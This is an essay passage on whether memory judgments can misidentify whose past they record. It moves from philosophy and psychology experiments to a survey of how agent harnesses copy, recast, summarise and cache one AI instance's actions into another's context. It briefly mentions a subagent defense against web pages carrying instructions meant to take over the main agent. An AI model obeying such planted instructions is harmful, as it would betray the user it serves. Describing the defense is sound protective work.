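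An opponent might accept that introspection is open to misidentification too. Morgan points out that philosophers who think memory is open to misidentification usually think the same of bodily feelings, and want to contrast both with knowledge of one's own mind. They would lose that contrast, though this will not persuade an opponent who never wanted it. Evans thought it important that there was no such contrast, and called the immunity of bodily judgments "the most powerful antidote to a Cartesian conception of the self", on which a person is really a mind. Coliva replies that a person could be a living animal even if only judgments about one's own mind were logically immune. Morgan agrees that nothing strictly follows about what a self is, but thinks such a contrast would need explaining, and sees it as an advantage of his view that there is no contrast to explain.

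One could also object that the two cases differ in what information reaches the second person. The man with the itch is wrong about his own sensation and learns nothing about the woman's pain. Larry's impression of the church is correct in detail, and he seems to be wrong only about whose visit it was. This difference helps Shoemaker only if Larry has some reason to trust the details once he learns that he was never there, since a vivid false memory could be just as detailed.

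### Knowledge from a false belief

Pryor accepted that someone like Larry would be guessing, so he turned to a man with more information. This man learns that some of his memories are quasi-memories and that none of his memories of being on a ship come from his own life. He isn't told whether they come from anyone else's. Pryor thought the man would have to give up "I was on a ship" but could still know that someone was.

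In his earlier paper, Morgan doubted that the man would know this, since the information does not settle it. He also argued that one could construct such a case for any fallible judgment. Someone who judges that a is F might learn that the judgment came not from a's being F but from either something else's being F or some ordinary mistake. If that were enough for vulnerability to wh-misidentification, only infallible judgments would be immune.

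Under Morgan's test, which does not involve giving anyone new information, a judgment "I was F" is vulnerable to wh-misidentification if the person could know, on the same grounds, that someone was F even though "I was F" is false. The gardener's belief about the small animal is vulnerable in the same way, because he can know from the smell that there is a skunk even if the small animal is not one. Larry's belief is not vulnerable if Evans was right about the shot in the dark. The test relies on the principle that nobody can gain knowledge by inferring it from a false belief. So if the gardener knows that there is a skunk while being wrong about the small animal, he cannot have inferred that knowledge from his belief about the animal.

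McGlynn objected that the principle may be false, and borrowed an example from Ted Warfield. A speaker counts 67 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are actually 66. The speaker still seems to know that he has enough, although he inferred it from a false belief.

In the 2024 paper, Morgan suggests that the speaker might really be relying on the true belief that there are roughly 67 people, or might be able to see at a glance that there are fewer than 100. But he concedes that he has no fully convincing reply, and from then on he assumes that people can get knowledge from a false belief. He can therefore no longer use his earlier test to show that memory is immune.

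At first, the concession seems to help Shoemaker. The speaker's count is unreliable about the exact number but very reliable about whether there are fewer than 100. A woman's memory could be reliable in a similar way. Suppose she never confuses dreams or films with memories, and the only mistake she could easily make is to take someone else's memory for her own. When she judges that she was on a ship, she may be wrong, but someone very probably was. Perhaps she even knows that someone was, and is wrong only about who.

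Morgan answers by giving the man with the itch the same advantages. Suppose the only mistake he could easily make about pain is to mistake an itch for pain when somebody else's pain has caused the itch. He is then just as reliable about whether someone is in pain. If the woman knows about the peculiarity of her memory, he can know about the peculiarity of his itches. Morgan concludes that there are several notions of wh-misidentification and no fact about which is the right one, but that none of them makes memory vulnerable without also making introspection vulnerable.

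This establishes that memory and introspection are either both immune or both not, which is less than Evans claimed. The patient in Shoemaker's world of transfusions knows, before anyone raises a doubt, that his quasi-memories come from somebody's past, so Morgan cannot say that the doubt supplied this knowledge. A follower of Evans could reply that the patient's grounds include what he knows about transfusions, so his error does not count against judgments that rest on memory alone. The reply is fair, because a judgment's immunity depends on its grounds, but it secures immunity only for people who have no reason to think about where their memories come from.

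Several philosophers who disagree about the tests still side with Evans about memory. McGlynn rejects Morgan's test but is inclined to agree with him that Pryor's notion does not help Shoemaker, though McGlynn has not worked out what the new definition implies for memory. Salje also thinks Shoemaker's challenge fails, for reasons to do with what "I" refers to in such cases.

### What would count as a failure

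The tests use different standards for when a judgment of the form "I was F" lacks immunity, and they do not all yield the same result for Larry.

| Test | What a case must show | Larry's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity among the grounds (Evans) | The judger took a particular person to have been F, falsely believed that he was that person, and for those reasons judged "I was F". | Not a failure, since Larry has no belief about Earl. |
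| Identity in the background (Coliva, Wright) | The judger would have to give up "I was F" if he doubted that he was the person his grounds came from, and he is not that person. To meet Morgan's objection, the grounds he already had must also support "someone was F". | A failure for Wright, but not if one adds Morgan's requirement. |
| Wh-misidentification (Pryor, McGlynn) | The judger's grounds support "someone was F" and lead him to think that it was he, but they do not come from his having been F. Pryor requires that they offer knowledge that someone was F, and McGlynn only that they justify believing it. | Pryor counts quasi-memory as a source of such failures. McGlynn doubts that this helps Shoemaker. |
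| Independent knowledge (Morgan's earlier test) | "I was F" is false, but the judger can know that someone was F on the same grounds, without further information. | Not a failure, if "someone was there" is a shot in the dark. |

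## People who remember doing what someone else did

Larry, Jane and the patient with the transfusions are imaginary, and no surgeon can perform the procedures in their stories. But ordinary people sometimes remember doing things they only watched, or having accidents that happened to a sister. If these mistakes are misidentifications, memory may not have even the de facto immunity that Shoemaker attributed to it.

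### Watching an action and remembering doing it

*Observation Inflation* (Lindner, Echterhoff and colleagues, 2010) reported three experiments in which people came to remember performing actions they had only seen. The team found the effect by accident while studying imagination, which can also make people think they have done something, according to the Association for Psychological Science's press release *False Memories of Self-Performance Result From Watching Others’ Actions*. Participants performed some simple actions, such as shaking a bottle, and then watched videos of someone else performing actions, some of which they had not performed. Two weeks later, they were asked which actions they had performed. They were much more likely to claim wrongly that they had performed an action if they had watched it, even when the experimenters warned them about the effect just before the test.

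Lindner (2009), in a dissertation also called *Observation Inflation*, reports an experiment with this design. Participants received 30 written instructions, carried out half of them and only read the rest. Fifteen participants then watched videos of some of the actions. Two weeks later, of the actions they had read but not carried out, this group claimed to have performed 23% of those they had watched five times and 5% of those they had watched once, which was about the same as the 6% for those they had not watched.

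The effect also depends on who is acting. Lindner, Schain and colleagues (2012), in *When Do We Confuse Self and Other in Action Memory?*, tested 58 fair-skinned students, some of whom watched a fair-skinned actor and some a dark-skinned one. Watching raised the rate of false claims to have performed an action by 21 percentage points with the fair-skinned actor and by 13 with the dark-skinned one. The researchers propose that people who watch a movement rehearse it in their own motor system, more readily when the actor belongs to their own group, and later mistake the trace of this rehearsal for a trace of acting.

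Psychologists disagree about this explanation. In *Is motor activity the key to the observation-inflation effect?*, Wang, Chen and Yue (2021) found that the effect shrank sharply when participants had to make a different movement while watching, which should interfere with the rehearsal. But in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*, Lange, Hollins and Bach (2017) found no reduction when people marched on the spot while watching. Wang and colleagues reply that Lange's participants had to think up their own actions, so they may have imagined some that their partners later performed.

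The usual design has a more serious weakness for the question of immunity. Participants have to say what they did in the first phase, but nobody performed the actions that participants only read about in that phase. The actor in the video performed them on another occasion. Strictly, then, a participant who says "I shook the bottle in the first phase" is wrong that anyone shook it then, not only about who did. Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024), in *Observation inflation as source confusion*, add that the test does not offer "I watched it" as an answer. A participant who clearly remembers that the action was part of the experiment may choose "performed" because no other option fits.

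Two later designs avoid these problems by having both parties act in the same session. In the first experiment by Lange and colleagues, a participant and a partner took turns making letters and shapes with their bodies. A day later, some participants had to repeat their own actions and others their partner's. Both groups included actions from the wrong person more often than they would have matched them by chance while inventing new shapes.

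In online experiments by Neszmélyi and Pfister, participants dragged pictures of objects into a box, told an on-screen partner to do it, or only read the instruction. In a test the next day that allowed only "yes, I performed it" or "no", they said they had performed 62% of the partner's actions. In a second experiment, 65 people could also answer that they had commanded the action, read it or never seen it, and they claimed only 26%. Much of the higher figure may therefore have come from how the question was asked.

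| Study | Partner's or actor's actions claimed as one's own | Actions only read, then claimed | Own actions credited to the partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lindner, after five viewings | 23% | 6% | not tested |
| Lindner and colleagues, fair-skinned actor | 27% | 6% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, watching without moving | 47% | 8% | not tested |
| Lange and colleagues, first experiment | 19% | none in the design | 17% |
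| Neszmélyi and Pfister, second experiment | 26% | 21% | 26% |

The last column suggests that people have no special tendency to remember other people's actions as their own. They lose track of who did what, and attribute their own actions to others about as often as they claim someone else's.

### Twins who dispute a memory

Participants have no stake in trivial laboratory actions, but *Twins dispute memory ownership* (Sheen, Kemp and Rubin, 2001) found similar confusions about events that people care about. The psychologists interviewed 20 pairs of adult twins together, asking for a memory in response to each of 45 words. They report in *Disputes over memory ownership* (2006) that the interviews produced 36 memories that both twins claimed or that each assigned to the other, and that the twins discovered 21 of these disputes only during the interview.

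The word "accident" reminded one 54-year-old woman of hurting her elbow and knee when a wheel came off her roller skate. Her identical twin objected that it had happened to her instead. They agreed that they had been on an old tennis court with a girl called Marie, and that one of them had skated home to fetch their mother. Each was sure she was the one who fell. One backed this up by recalling how bumpy the court was, with grass growing in it, but both had skated there, so either could have remembered that.

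The psychologists asked 40 other pairs directly, and 26 could name at least one such dispute. Siblings and friends have them too, though less often. İkier and Tekcan (2003), in *Whose life is it anyway?*, found more disputes among identical twins than among fraternal twins, but Sheen and colleagues did not find this difference.

It is usually impossible to establish which twin is right. Six parents each named ten events that they remembered happening to only one of their twins. The twins disputed two of these 60 events with each other, and in ten other cases they agreed with each other but contradicted their parent. Some of these people must be remembering as their own something that happened to their twin, because it is hard to believe that most of the disputes arose from similar things happening to both, as when two sisters fall on different days.

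In a collection of 77 disputed memories, nearly all from twins, people claimed 27 of the 34 misfortunes and all ten achievements as their own. They claimed only three of the 21 acts of wrongdoing and assigned 15 to the other person. People's wishes seem to affect whom they remember as having done something, which would be surprising if a memory by itself identified whose it was.

Some people deliberately borrow others' memories. Most of the students surveyed by Brown, Croft Caderao and colleagues in *Borrowing Personal Memories* (2015) admitted to having told someone else's story as their own or to having used details from someone else's experience. According to New York Magazine's *Alan Brown, Psychology, great story, do you mind if I steal it?* (2015), 447 students took part, and the researchers could not check their answers. A student who knowingly tells a cousin's story as his own is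 lying, and has not misidentified anyone. But a substantial percentage of the students were unsure whether some experience was theirs or somebody else's. A story that begins as a lie may become a memory after enough tellings, though a one-time survey cannot show that this happened.

### The man whose memories did not feel like his

Klein and Nichols's patient, known as R.B., had the opposite trouble after a car hit him while he was cycling. He clearly remembered being at the beach with his family as a child, but compared the memory to looking at a photograph of someone else's holiday. He did feel that facts about himself, such as having a degree from MIT, were his own, but he didn't feel that way about his memories of studying there. His sense of owning his memories later came back.

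R.B. never seriously doubted that the scenes he remembered, including the one of the boy on the beach, belonged to his life, because they fitted together and led up to the present. He therefore had a reason for thinking the boy was himself, which most people neither have nor need. His judgment "I was on that beach" came to depend at least partly on an identification, which could be mistaken. If someone had slipped a memory of a stranger's holiday among his own, and it had fitted well enough, he could not have told it apart by a feeling of ownership, because his own memories lacked that feeling too.

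This makes R.B. the closest real-life case to Parfit's Jane, and it supports Parfit's suggestion that the belief "this is my past" can be separate from the memory. The case is less of a problem for Evans than it first appears, because R.B. described the scene as one with himself in it, so the memory may have still represented him after he lost the feeling that it was his.

### Whether the twins misidentify anyone

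Suppose a scar proves that the roller-skating accident happened to the other sister. The twin who was wrong has to give up "I fell", but she still knows that one of them fell, because she was on the court and saw it. In this respect she is a better example for Shoemaker's side than Larry, whose claim that someone was in the Sagrada Familia would be a guess. Her memory comes from a real fall, and if what she now remembers preserves the knowledge she gained by seeing it, she seems to meet Pryor's conditions for wh-misidentification.

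It is less clear that she is wrong only about who fell. She may have kept a memory of the scene and lost track of whose fall it was. According to the source-monitoring theory, which Lange and colleagues favour over motor rehearsal, people work out later where a memory came from, using what it contains, such as sights, thoughts and feelings, rather than storing a label for its source. On this account the twin remembers seeing a girl fall and wrongly takes the girl to be herself. Shoemaker never claimed immunity for this kind of misidentification, which also occurs in the case of the man who remembers a blushing face in a mirror.

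Alternatively, she may now seem to remember the fall from the inside, including the pain in her knee. Her sister's pain never reached her, so this part of the memory cannot be a record of what her sister felt. Memory rebuilds events from what has survived and fills in the gaps, and here it has added a pain and a point of view that she never had. She has a false memory of an accident of her own, built partly from a true memory of watching her sister's. A quasi-memory of the fall from the inside would have to come from her sister's own awareness of it. The pain she seems to remember may resemble her sister's, but only because falls tend to hurt in similar ways.

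The same two explanations could apply to the people who watched someone shake a bottle. Watching may leave a motor trace, so that they seem to remember how shaking it felt, though that feeling is not a memory of what the actor felt. Or they may lose track of who shook it, which fits more easily with the fact that people also attribute their own actions to others. A few of the answers may not come from a memory of anyone's action. In the 2012 experiment, the students who saw the fair-skinned actor correctly recognised 79% of the actions they had both performed and watched, but only 46% of those they had performed but not watched. Watching an action made them more likely to say "performed" whether or not they had performed it, which could happen if watching simply made the action more familiar.

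The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations because they record which answer people choose, not what they seem to remember. It would help to ask those who wrongly claim an action whether they recall it through their own eyes and whether they recall how it felt. İkier and Tekcan count the twins' disputed memories as false memories. That seems right for any twin who now remembers a pain she never felt, but may not be for one who remembers only the scene.

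### Fernández's restriction to accurate memories

In *Memory and immunity to error through misidentification*, Jordi Fernández (2014) gives a general reason for denying that such cases count against immunity. He argues that a memory of an event also represents a past perception of the event, which in turn represents how things stood in relation to the perceiver. On this view, to remember a dog running towards you is to remember being the person the dog was running towards.

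In *Memory: A Self-Referential Account* (2019), Fernández applies this to judgments based on "a full and accurate memory". On his definition, a judgment "I was F" fails to be immune only if its grounds could meet four conditions together:

1. They represent someone as having been F.
2. They are fully accurate.
3. The judger wrongly believes that he is that person.
4. "I was F" is false because of this mistake.

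These conditions cannot all hold for memory if Fernández is right about what memories represent. On his view, a memory represents, among other things, that it comes from the rememberer's own perception of the event. Larry's memory of the church comes from Earl's perception, so it is inaccurate even if it depicts the church correctly. The twin who wrongly remembers falling also has an inaccurate memory, because she never perceived a fall of her own. The second condition fails in both cases, so neither person is a counterexample.

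Steven James objects that this makes immunity too easy to secure. In *Immunity to error through misidentification and the functionalist, self-reflexive account* (2021), he discusses Aunt Gayle, a character in the cartoon *Bob's Burgers* who fondly remembers the actress Delta Burke winking at her in New York. Her sister Linda says the wink was for Linda, and James asks the reader to suppose that Linda is right and Gayle is sincere. Gayle was there and saw the wink, and is wrong only about who it was for. James argues that her mental image counts as a memory even on Fernández's own theory, because it plays a memory's part in producing beliefs about the past.

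Fernández can reply that Gayle's memory is inaccurate. But then, James argues, memory is immune only because the definition excludes every case in which someone is wrong about who it was. Gayle can sensibly wonder whether she was the one who got the wink, while someone with a headache has no need to wonder whose it is. Immunity also doesn't depend on accuracy in the case of sensations, since someone who mistakes an itch for a pain still has no doubt about whose sensation it is.

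Shoemaker's first statement of the thesis was also restricted to full and accurate memories, and Fernández has separate arguments for his account of what memories represent, so the charge that he wins by definition is a little unfair. But James is right that, if the account is correct, it already explains how people are aware of themselves in memory, and the immunity adds nothing further. The immunity also gives Gayle no assurance, because she would first have to know that her memory was accurate, which includes knowing whether she was the one who got the wink.

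In *Episodic memory is not immune to error through misidentification*, Kourken Michaelian had already used observer memories to argue against Fernández. In these memories, people see a past scene from the outside, with themselves as one of the figures. A woman may, for example, remember giving a speech as the audience would have seen her. James adds that Michaelian shares his doubt that a process that keeps rebuilding memories could protect people from this one kind of mistake. Fernández denied in his book that observer memories threaten immunity.

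Observer memories, in which people see themselves from the outside, help to explain the twins' disputes. If people only remembered their own actions through their own eyes, a twin who pictured a girl falling over in front of her could conclude that the girl was her sister. But because people also have observer memories, the girl could be the twin herself.

### What is left of de facto immunity

Shoemaker could accept this evidence, because none of these studies shows that one person's awareness of acting entered another person's memory. If de facto immunity means only that nobody quasi-remembers other people's actions from the inside, the studies are not evidence against it.

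But Shoemaker expected the error only where causal chains branch or merge. The twins have only their own pasts to remember, and some of them still make what feels to them like the same mistake. People spend much of their lives watching others, and what they see can provide the material for a memory of doing it themselves.

The woman's memory of locking the back door is therefore less secure against misidentification than it seemed. Suppose that her husband locks it most nights while she stands in the kitchen. One morning she may seem to remember turning the key when she actually watched him turn it, and it would then be reasonable to ask whether she is sure it was her. A defender of immunity can correctly reply that she does not *really* remember turning the key, and that if she did, there would be no question about who turned it. But she cannot tell from how the memory seems to her whether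 she really remembers it.

People can normally take it for granted that they did what they remember doing. The laboratory effects are strongest for small actions that people have watched several times, and the disputed memories mostly date from childhood. Sheen and colleagues note that nobody in their collection disputed who had been in a serious accident or seen someone die, perhaps because a scar or a parent's word can usually settle such matters. People have less reason to trust a memory of doing something that they and someone close to them have both done, or might have done, many times.

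## How one instance's actions enter another's record

The twin who wrongly remembers falling off her skate built that memory only from her own view of the accident, because she had no access to what her sister felt. A harness, however, can copy one agent instance's record of its actions word for word into another instance's context. The information available to the second instance then depends on how the harness labels the copy and how much of it remains.

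Suppose that at 14:02 an instance called A deletes a table named "orders" from a company's database. At 15:00, an engineer asks another instance, B, "Did you delete the orders table?" B did not, but its context may contain the deletion in any of these forms:

| Form | Role tag | What B's record contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inherited assistant message | Assistant | A request, made at 14:02, to run the command that deletes the orders table, followed by the database's confirmation under the "tool" tag |
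| Recast report | User | "For context: [agent_A] said: I have deleted the orders table." |
| Unsigned first-person summary | Depends on the harness | "I cleaned up the test data and deleted the orders table." |
| Signed entry | Tool, if B reads it from a file | "14:02, instance A: deleted the orders table." |

### Handoffs with the full history

OpenAI publishes a kit for building agents called the Agents SDK. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two ways for one agent to involve another. In a handoff, the second agent takes control and replies to the user. Alternatively, the first agent can use the second as a tool, staying in control and working the second agent's answer into its own reply.

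An agent hands off a conversation by calling a tool with a name like "transfer_to_refund_agent". According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, it is then as though the new agent "takes over the conversation", and it can see the entire earlier history. If agent A deleted a table and then handed off to agent B, B's context contains the deletion request as an assistant message. Nothing in that message marks it as A's, and the harness will put the same tag on B's own messages. Whether B treats the request as its own depends on how the model responds to role tags.

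B may still be able to tell that another agent produced the earlier assistant messages, because the history normally includes the call that transferred the conversation. OpenAI also recommends that developers explain handoffs in each agent's instructions, which should make this easier. But developers can filter the history before B receives it, and the SDK has a ready-made filter that removes all tool calls. This filter would remove the deletion command, and presumably the transfer call too, but leave any message in which A told the user "I have deleted the orders table." B would then see A's claim without the transfer call that could show another agent made it.

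OpenAI has changed the default twice. According to its *Release process/changelog*, version 0.6.0 packed the whole history into a single message, which began by describing it as the conversation "between the user and the previous agent". This wording attributed the earlier actions to someone else, although the message still had the assistant tag. OpenAI said at the time that it had evaluated the new format and thought it worked better. Version 0.7.0 made the format opt-in. The changelog gives no reason for the reversal and lists no further change to this default up to version 0.13.0. So B gets A's messages just as A left them unless a developer chooses otherwise.

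### Google's two translations

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) does not pass on the messages unchanged. In *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*, Lin (2025) explains that role tags give a model no built-in way to tell "Assistant A" from "Assistant B". Lin warns that a new agent shown the previous agent's assistant messages as they are "will hallucinate that it performed those actions". Lin leads the technical work on ADK and is presumably drawing on experience with it, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

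ADK logs everything that happens in a session and builds a new context from the log each time it calls the model. As it builds the context, it can translate another agent's contributions in two ways. What Lin calls "narrative casting" turns A's assistant messages into reports of what A said. "Action attribution" marks or summarises A's tool calls so that B can use the results without mistaking the calls for its own. In the example, B would receive a note that agent_A had deleted the table, instead of a deletion request under B's own tag.

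*fix*, a revision of ADK's source by the developer Jacksunwei, has the harness give the recast message the user role, begin it with "For context:" and put "[agent_A] said:" before A's text. The harness leaves out A's "thoughts", the reasoning that a model produces before its answer, so B may learn what A did without learning why. Using the user role also has a drawback, because that role otherwise belongs to whoever set the task, and only the name in brackets distinguishes A's words from the user's.

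ADK identifies other agents' messages by agent name. If instances A and B ran under the same name in one session, A's messages would presumably reach B untranslated. ADK can also run agents in parallel on separate branches of the log, hiding each branch's events from the others.

A developer's post on Google's forum, *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*, describes a pair of agents, one to summarise an article and one to translate the summary into Spanish. The translator's context contained a user message that began "[summarizer_agent] said:" and repeated the first agent's whole output. The developer had tried to prevent this with a setting that Lin describes as leaving the new agent with no earlier history, but in version 1.16.0 it removed only the user's original message. According to the post, the ADK team regards the automatic reports as intentional.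 The developer eventually removed them by deleting the entire history before each call to the model.

### Forks

After a handoff, A has normally finished its part, whereas after a fork both instances have the history and may be working at the same time. Anthropic describes a fork in Claude Code, its coding agent, as a subagent that inherits the entire conversation so far, along with the same instructions, tools and model. A user can start one with a command, and the model can also start one itself unless someone turns the feature off.

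If A starts B at 13:50, the two have the same history up to that point, but only A's record contains the deletion. If A starts B at 14:10, B's context also contains the deletion as an assistant message. To answer the engineer correctly, B then has to know that it did not exist at 14:02. B can't learn this from the shared history, because A's copy is identical, so the harness has to add the information after the fork.

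*Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) describes how Deep Agents, a harness from the software company LangChain, prepares the history for a fork. Deep Agents removes A's request to start the fork, which is the last item in the history, and adds a user message containing the task and a fixed preamble explaining the new instance's role. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design*, written for another coding agent, keeps A's last message and adds placeholder results and the new task after it. Two forks started together therefore differ only in their final lines.

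OpenAI has its own version, which its *Changelog* (2026) dates to July 2026. As OpenAI's *Multi-agent* explains, the model decides how much of its history to pass to a subagent, and can pass on all of it. The first agent is called "/root", and the harness tells each subagent that the address on its messages, such as "/root/reviewer", is its identity. If B knows that it is "/root/reviewer", it can infer that "/root" produced the assistant messages from before the fork. But those messages are still under the assistant tag, so B has to infer this itself.

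### Reading text again and reusing calculations

Some routes let an instance reuse part of another's processing as well as its text. When a model processes a text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, on which its next words depend. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that the service stores the results of processing the beginning of a request and reuses them when another request begins in exactly the same way. If anything in this shared beginning changes, the service recomputes everything after the change. Each model also has its own cache, so a different model must process the whole text again.

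A fork in Claude Code meets these conditions because its instructions, tools and history are identical to A's. B can therefore continue from the activations that the service computed for A, without processing the deletion request again. A handoff usually doesn't meet them, because B's own instructions come first in the context. Google's translation doesn't either, because ADK changes the text when it rewrites the deletion as agent_A's, and the model then has to process that message and everything after it again. Deep Agents avoids this reprocessing by putting its preamble at the end, which leaves the earlier text unchanged.

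Cached activations link A's processing to B's without any reading in between, so they may seem more like a memory than a transcript does. This could matter for Shoemaker's requirement of the right kind of causal chain. But the service could recompute the same activations from the text, and the cache doesn't give even A privileged access to its own past. According to Anthropic, the latest exchange is new in each request, so the service has to process A's own deletion request as input before it can reuse the results.

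The cache also expires. Claude Code lets developers choose a lifetime of five minutes or one hour for a subagent's requests. If no instance uses the cached history between 14:02 and 15:00, B has to process the deletion request from scratch under the five-minute setting, but can reuse the earlier calculations under the one-hour setting. B's context contains the same words in both cases, so there is no reason to expect a different answer.

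### Reports from subagents

Now suppose that B starts A to do some of the work. In Claude Code, a subagent that is not a fork begins with only its instructions, a description of the task and some information about the project. According to Anthropic, the subagent's tool calls and their results stay in its own context, and only its final message returns to the parent. A subagent doing research can therefore read dozens of files without filling up the main conversation. But B then has only A's account of what A did. If A reports "Removed the unused tables", B cannot tell from its own context whether the orders table was one of them.

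Claude Code puts such a report under a header that marks it as a subagent's output. It also inserts a backslash into lines of the report that begin with "Assistant:" or "Human:" so that they aren't mistaken for part of the conversation. Anthropic's main concern is that a subagent may have read a web page containing instructions meant to take over the main agent. The precaution also helps prevent a line of A's report from looking like something B produced.

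Reports can pass through several agents. Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation, and each subagent normally reports to the agent that started it. Suppose A's own subagent deletes the orders table, and A then reports to B, "I deleted the orders table." The header correctly marks the report as a subagent's output, but the name of the instance that ran the command is missing.

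OpenAI's multi-agent feature puts the sender's name on every message that one agent sends another. But in the records it gives developers, the "agent" field on these messages contains the *recipient's* name, and the sender's name is in a separate "author" field. A program that rebuilt a history from the "agent" field would attribute these messages to their recipients.

Other designs put the report under the parent's own role tag. In Grida, a software project with its own agent harness, a subagent can work in the background while its parent continues. When the subagent finishes, the harness inserts its result into the parent's session as a synthetic assistant message, which the designers intend the parent to treat like a tool result. But if subagent A's result is "I deleted the orders table" and the harness doesn't add A's name, parent B's record contains a first-person sentence under B's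 own role tag that B never produced.

### Notes and memory stores that several instances write

Two instances can also exchange information through shared files, without sending each other anything. In OpenAI's Agents API, released as a public beta in September 2026, the main agent and its subagents share the same files. A can add a line to a notes file at 14:02, and B can read it at 15:00. OpenAI records which agent ran each command, and a developer can look up the subagent's ID, which is blank if the main agent ran it. But this information is in the service's records, and the notes file contains only what the agents put there.

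From the entry "14:02, instance A: deleted the orders table", B can tell that another instance deleted the table, provided B knows its own label. The same applies to a label like "worker-3". Each label also has to belong to only one instance. In Claude Code, a newer agent can take over an earlier agent's name, so the harness does not deliver a message if the name now refers to a different agent than before. A text file has no such check. It is also safer for the harness to sign entries than for the agent to do so, because an agent that is confused about which instance it is may sign with the wrong name.

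Agents leave many notes unsigned because they write them for their own later use. Claude Code can give a subagent a persistent memory so it can learn from one session to the next, although every new invocation creates a new instance. A user can also have Claude Code resume an old subagent, which then keeps its full history. If A leaves the note "I deleted the orders table", and B starts later under the same description and reads it, B cannot tell from the "I" whether the action was A's or its own.

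The instance that writes the note may not be the one that acted. Bengre and Curme suggest using a fork as a "memory agent", which inherits the whole conversation and picks out decisions and preferences worth keeping. If such a fork of A writes "I deleted the orders table", it is describing something A did before the fork started. B then reads a third instance's account of A's action.

ADK can automatically build a searchable memory from material in finished sessions. An agent can search this memory itself, or the harness can look for passages related to the user's latest message and add them to the context before the model runs. At 15:00, the harness might use the engineer's question about the orders table to find a passage from A's session. If the passage doesn't name A, the messages that made clear who was acting may not be retrieved with it.

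### Summaries that merge several histories

Compaction can remove the signs of authorship even when earlier steps preserved them. Claude Code's harness sends the model its full history, followed by an instruction to summarise it, and then replaces the history with the summary. Claude Code and OpenAI's multi-agent feature both compact each agent's context separately, but B's summary can still include parts of A's past, because B's context may already contain A's messages from a handoff or fork, or reports that A sent back.

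ADK goes further by compacting the session log, which can include events from several agents. Once the log reaches a set size, a model summarises a stretch of older events, and ADK adds the summary to the log as a new event. ADK can then drop the originals. Whether the summary still names the agents depends on the model and its instructions.

Suppose that A deletes the orders table at 14:02 and hands the conversation to B, which cleans up test data for the next half-hour. At 14:50 the harness compacts B's context. The model that writes the summary works from one long series of assistant messages, and it might reasonably produce "I cleaned up the test data and deleted the orders table." Both actions happened, but it was A that deleted the table. B's context no longer contains the deletion command, its time or the transfer call that separated A's work from B's. Even Google's recast report could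 lose its attribution to A, if the summary shortens "agent_A said it deleted the orders table" to "deleted the orders table".

The AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies work towards shared goals, offers some evidence of how repeated summarising changes an agent's memory. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, explains that each agent updates its memory file after 40 actions and summarises the file when it gets too long. After enough rounds, the file may keep only a conclusion, such as "I verified before reporting", without the accompanying doubts or reasoning. Within a session, agents often catch a mistake by checking the log of their actions, but later sessions start from the summary and tend to accept it. Kozobarich is concerned with lost context rather than mistaken authorship, but a summary can drop the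 name of whoever did something as easily as a doubt about whether it was done properly, and other agents in the Village may then repeat the result in shared documents.

Compaction can also make an agent's own past look like someone else's. In *Codex compression/compaction*, sam-saffron-jarvis (2026) analysed the published code of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in March 2026. When Codex runs on a model from another company, the harness prompts the model to write a summary for "another LLM that will resume the task". It then gives the summary back to the same model in a user message that introduces it as the work of "another language model". If B had deleted the orders table itself and then gone through this procedure, its record at 15:00 would attribute the deletion to another model, and B could wrongly tell the engineer that it had not deleted the table. Codex uses a different procedure for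 OpenAI's own models, without this introduction.

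## How a language model tells its own messages from others'

Suppose B takes over A's conversation with the full history, so that A's request to delete the orders table is in B's context under the assistant tag. When the engineer asks B whether it deleted the table, B's answer may depend on that tag. It may also depend on the request itself, since A may have worded it in a way that B's model would not have, or done something that B's model would have been unlikely to do at that point. Researchers can separate these influences by putting any text they like under the assistant tag.

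### One text under three tags

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) covers 25 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers put each of 150 short, neutral descriptions, such as a list of the entries on a ledger page, into a conversation as an assistant message, a user message or a system message. The three versions differed only in the tag, meaning the markers that the model's chat template puts around a message.

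Text in the model's role can come from another source, as it did in this study, where every model got the same prepared texts in Chinese or English. Li and colleagues call a message the model's "own" if the conversation assigns it to the model's role. They chose this definition on the grounds that a deployed model's only record of what it wrote is its context. With this definition, the test also closely resembles a handoff, in which the record assigns A's messages to B's role.

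They first looked for a difference inside the models. A model processes a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through dozens of layers. At each layer every token has a state, which is a long list of numbers. For a single token at a single layer, the formula that Li and colleagues give for this state amounts to

$$h_r \approx c + s_r\,u + e_r$$

Here $h_r$ is the token's state when the message has role $r$, which is $A$ for assistant, $U$ for user or $S$ for system. The term $c$ is the part that stays the same in every role, which is the content of the message and whatever the model is computing from it. The self-index offset $u$ is the shift in the state when the message is the model's own. The factor $s_r$ is 1 for an assistant message and 0 otherwise, so $u$ applies only to assistant messages. The term $e_r$ contains everything else, including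 any difference between user and system messages. The values of $c$, $u$ and $e_r$ can differ from token to token and from layer to layer.

If the offset is large compared with the leftover term, the user and system versions of a message should lie close together and the assistant version should stand apart. The researchers measured this with the ratio

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

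where $D_{US}$ is the distance between the states of the user and system versions, and so on for the other pairs. A ratio near 1 means that the assistant version is no more separate than the other two are from each other, and a ratio near 0 means that it stands far apart. In Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, the words "assistant", "user" and "system" themselves are almost equally far apart before any processing, with a ratio of 0.98. After the first layer, the ratio for the text of the message is already 0.26.

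A layer counts as carrying the self-index if the assistant version is the odd one out in at least 80% of the 75 held-out texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of its depth carries it. Thirteen of the 25 models meet this standard.

To check whether any change to the text around a message would have a similar effect, the team left the message under the user tag and changed one ordinary word in a sentence before it, for example from "the hospital's record" to "the school's record". In the models that could also recognise their own messages, this changed the next-token predictions by a median of only 8% as much as switching the message from user to assistant did. In the models with neither ability, it changed them 81% as much, so switching the tag had little more effect than changing an ordinary word.

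### Which models answer "you"

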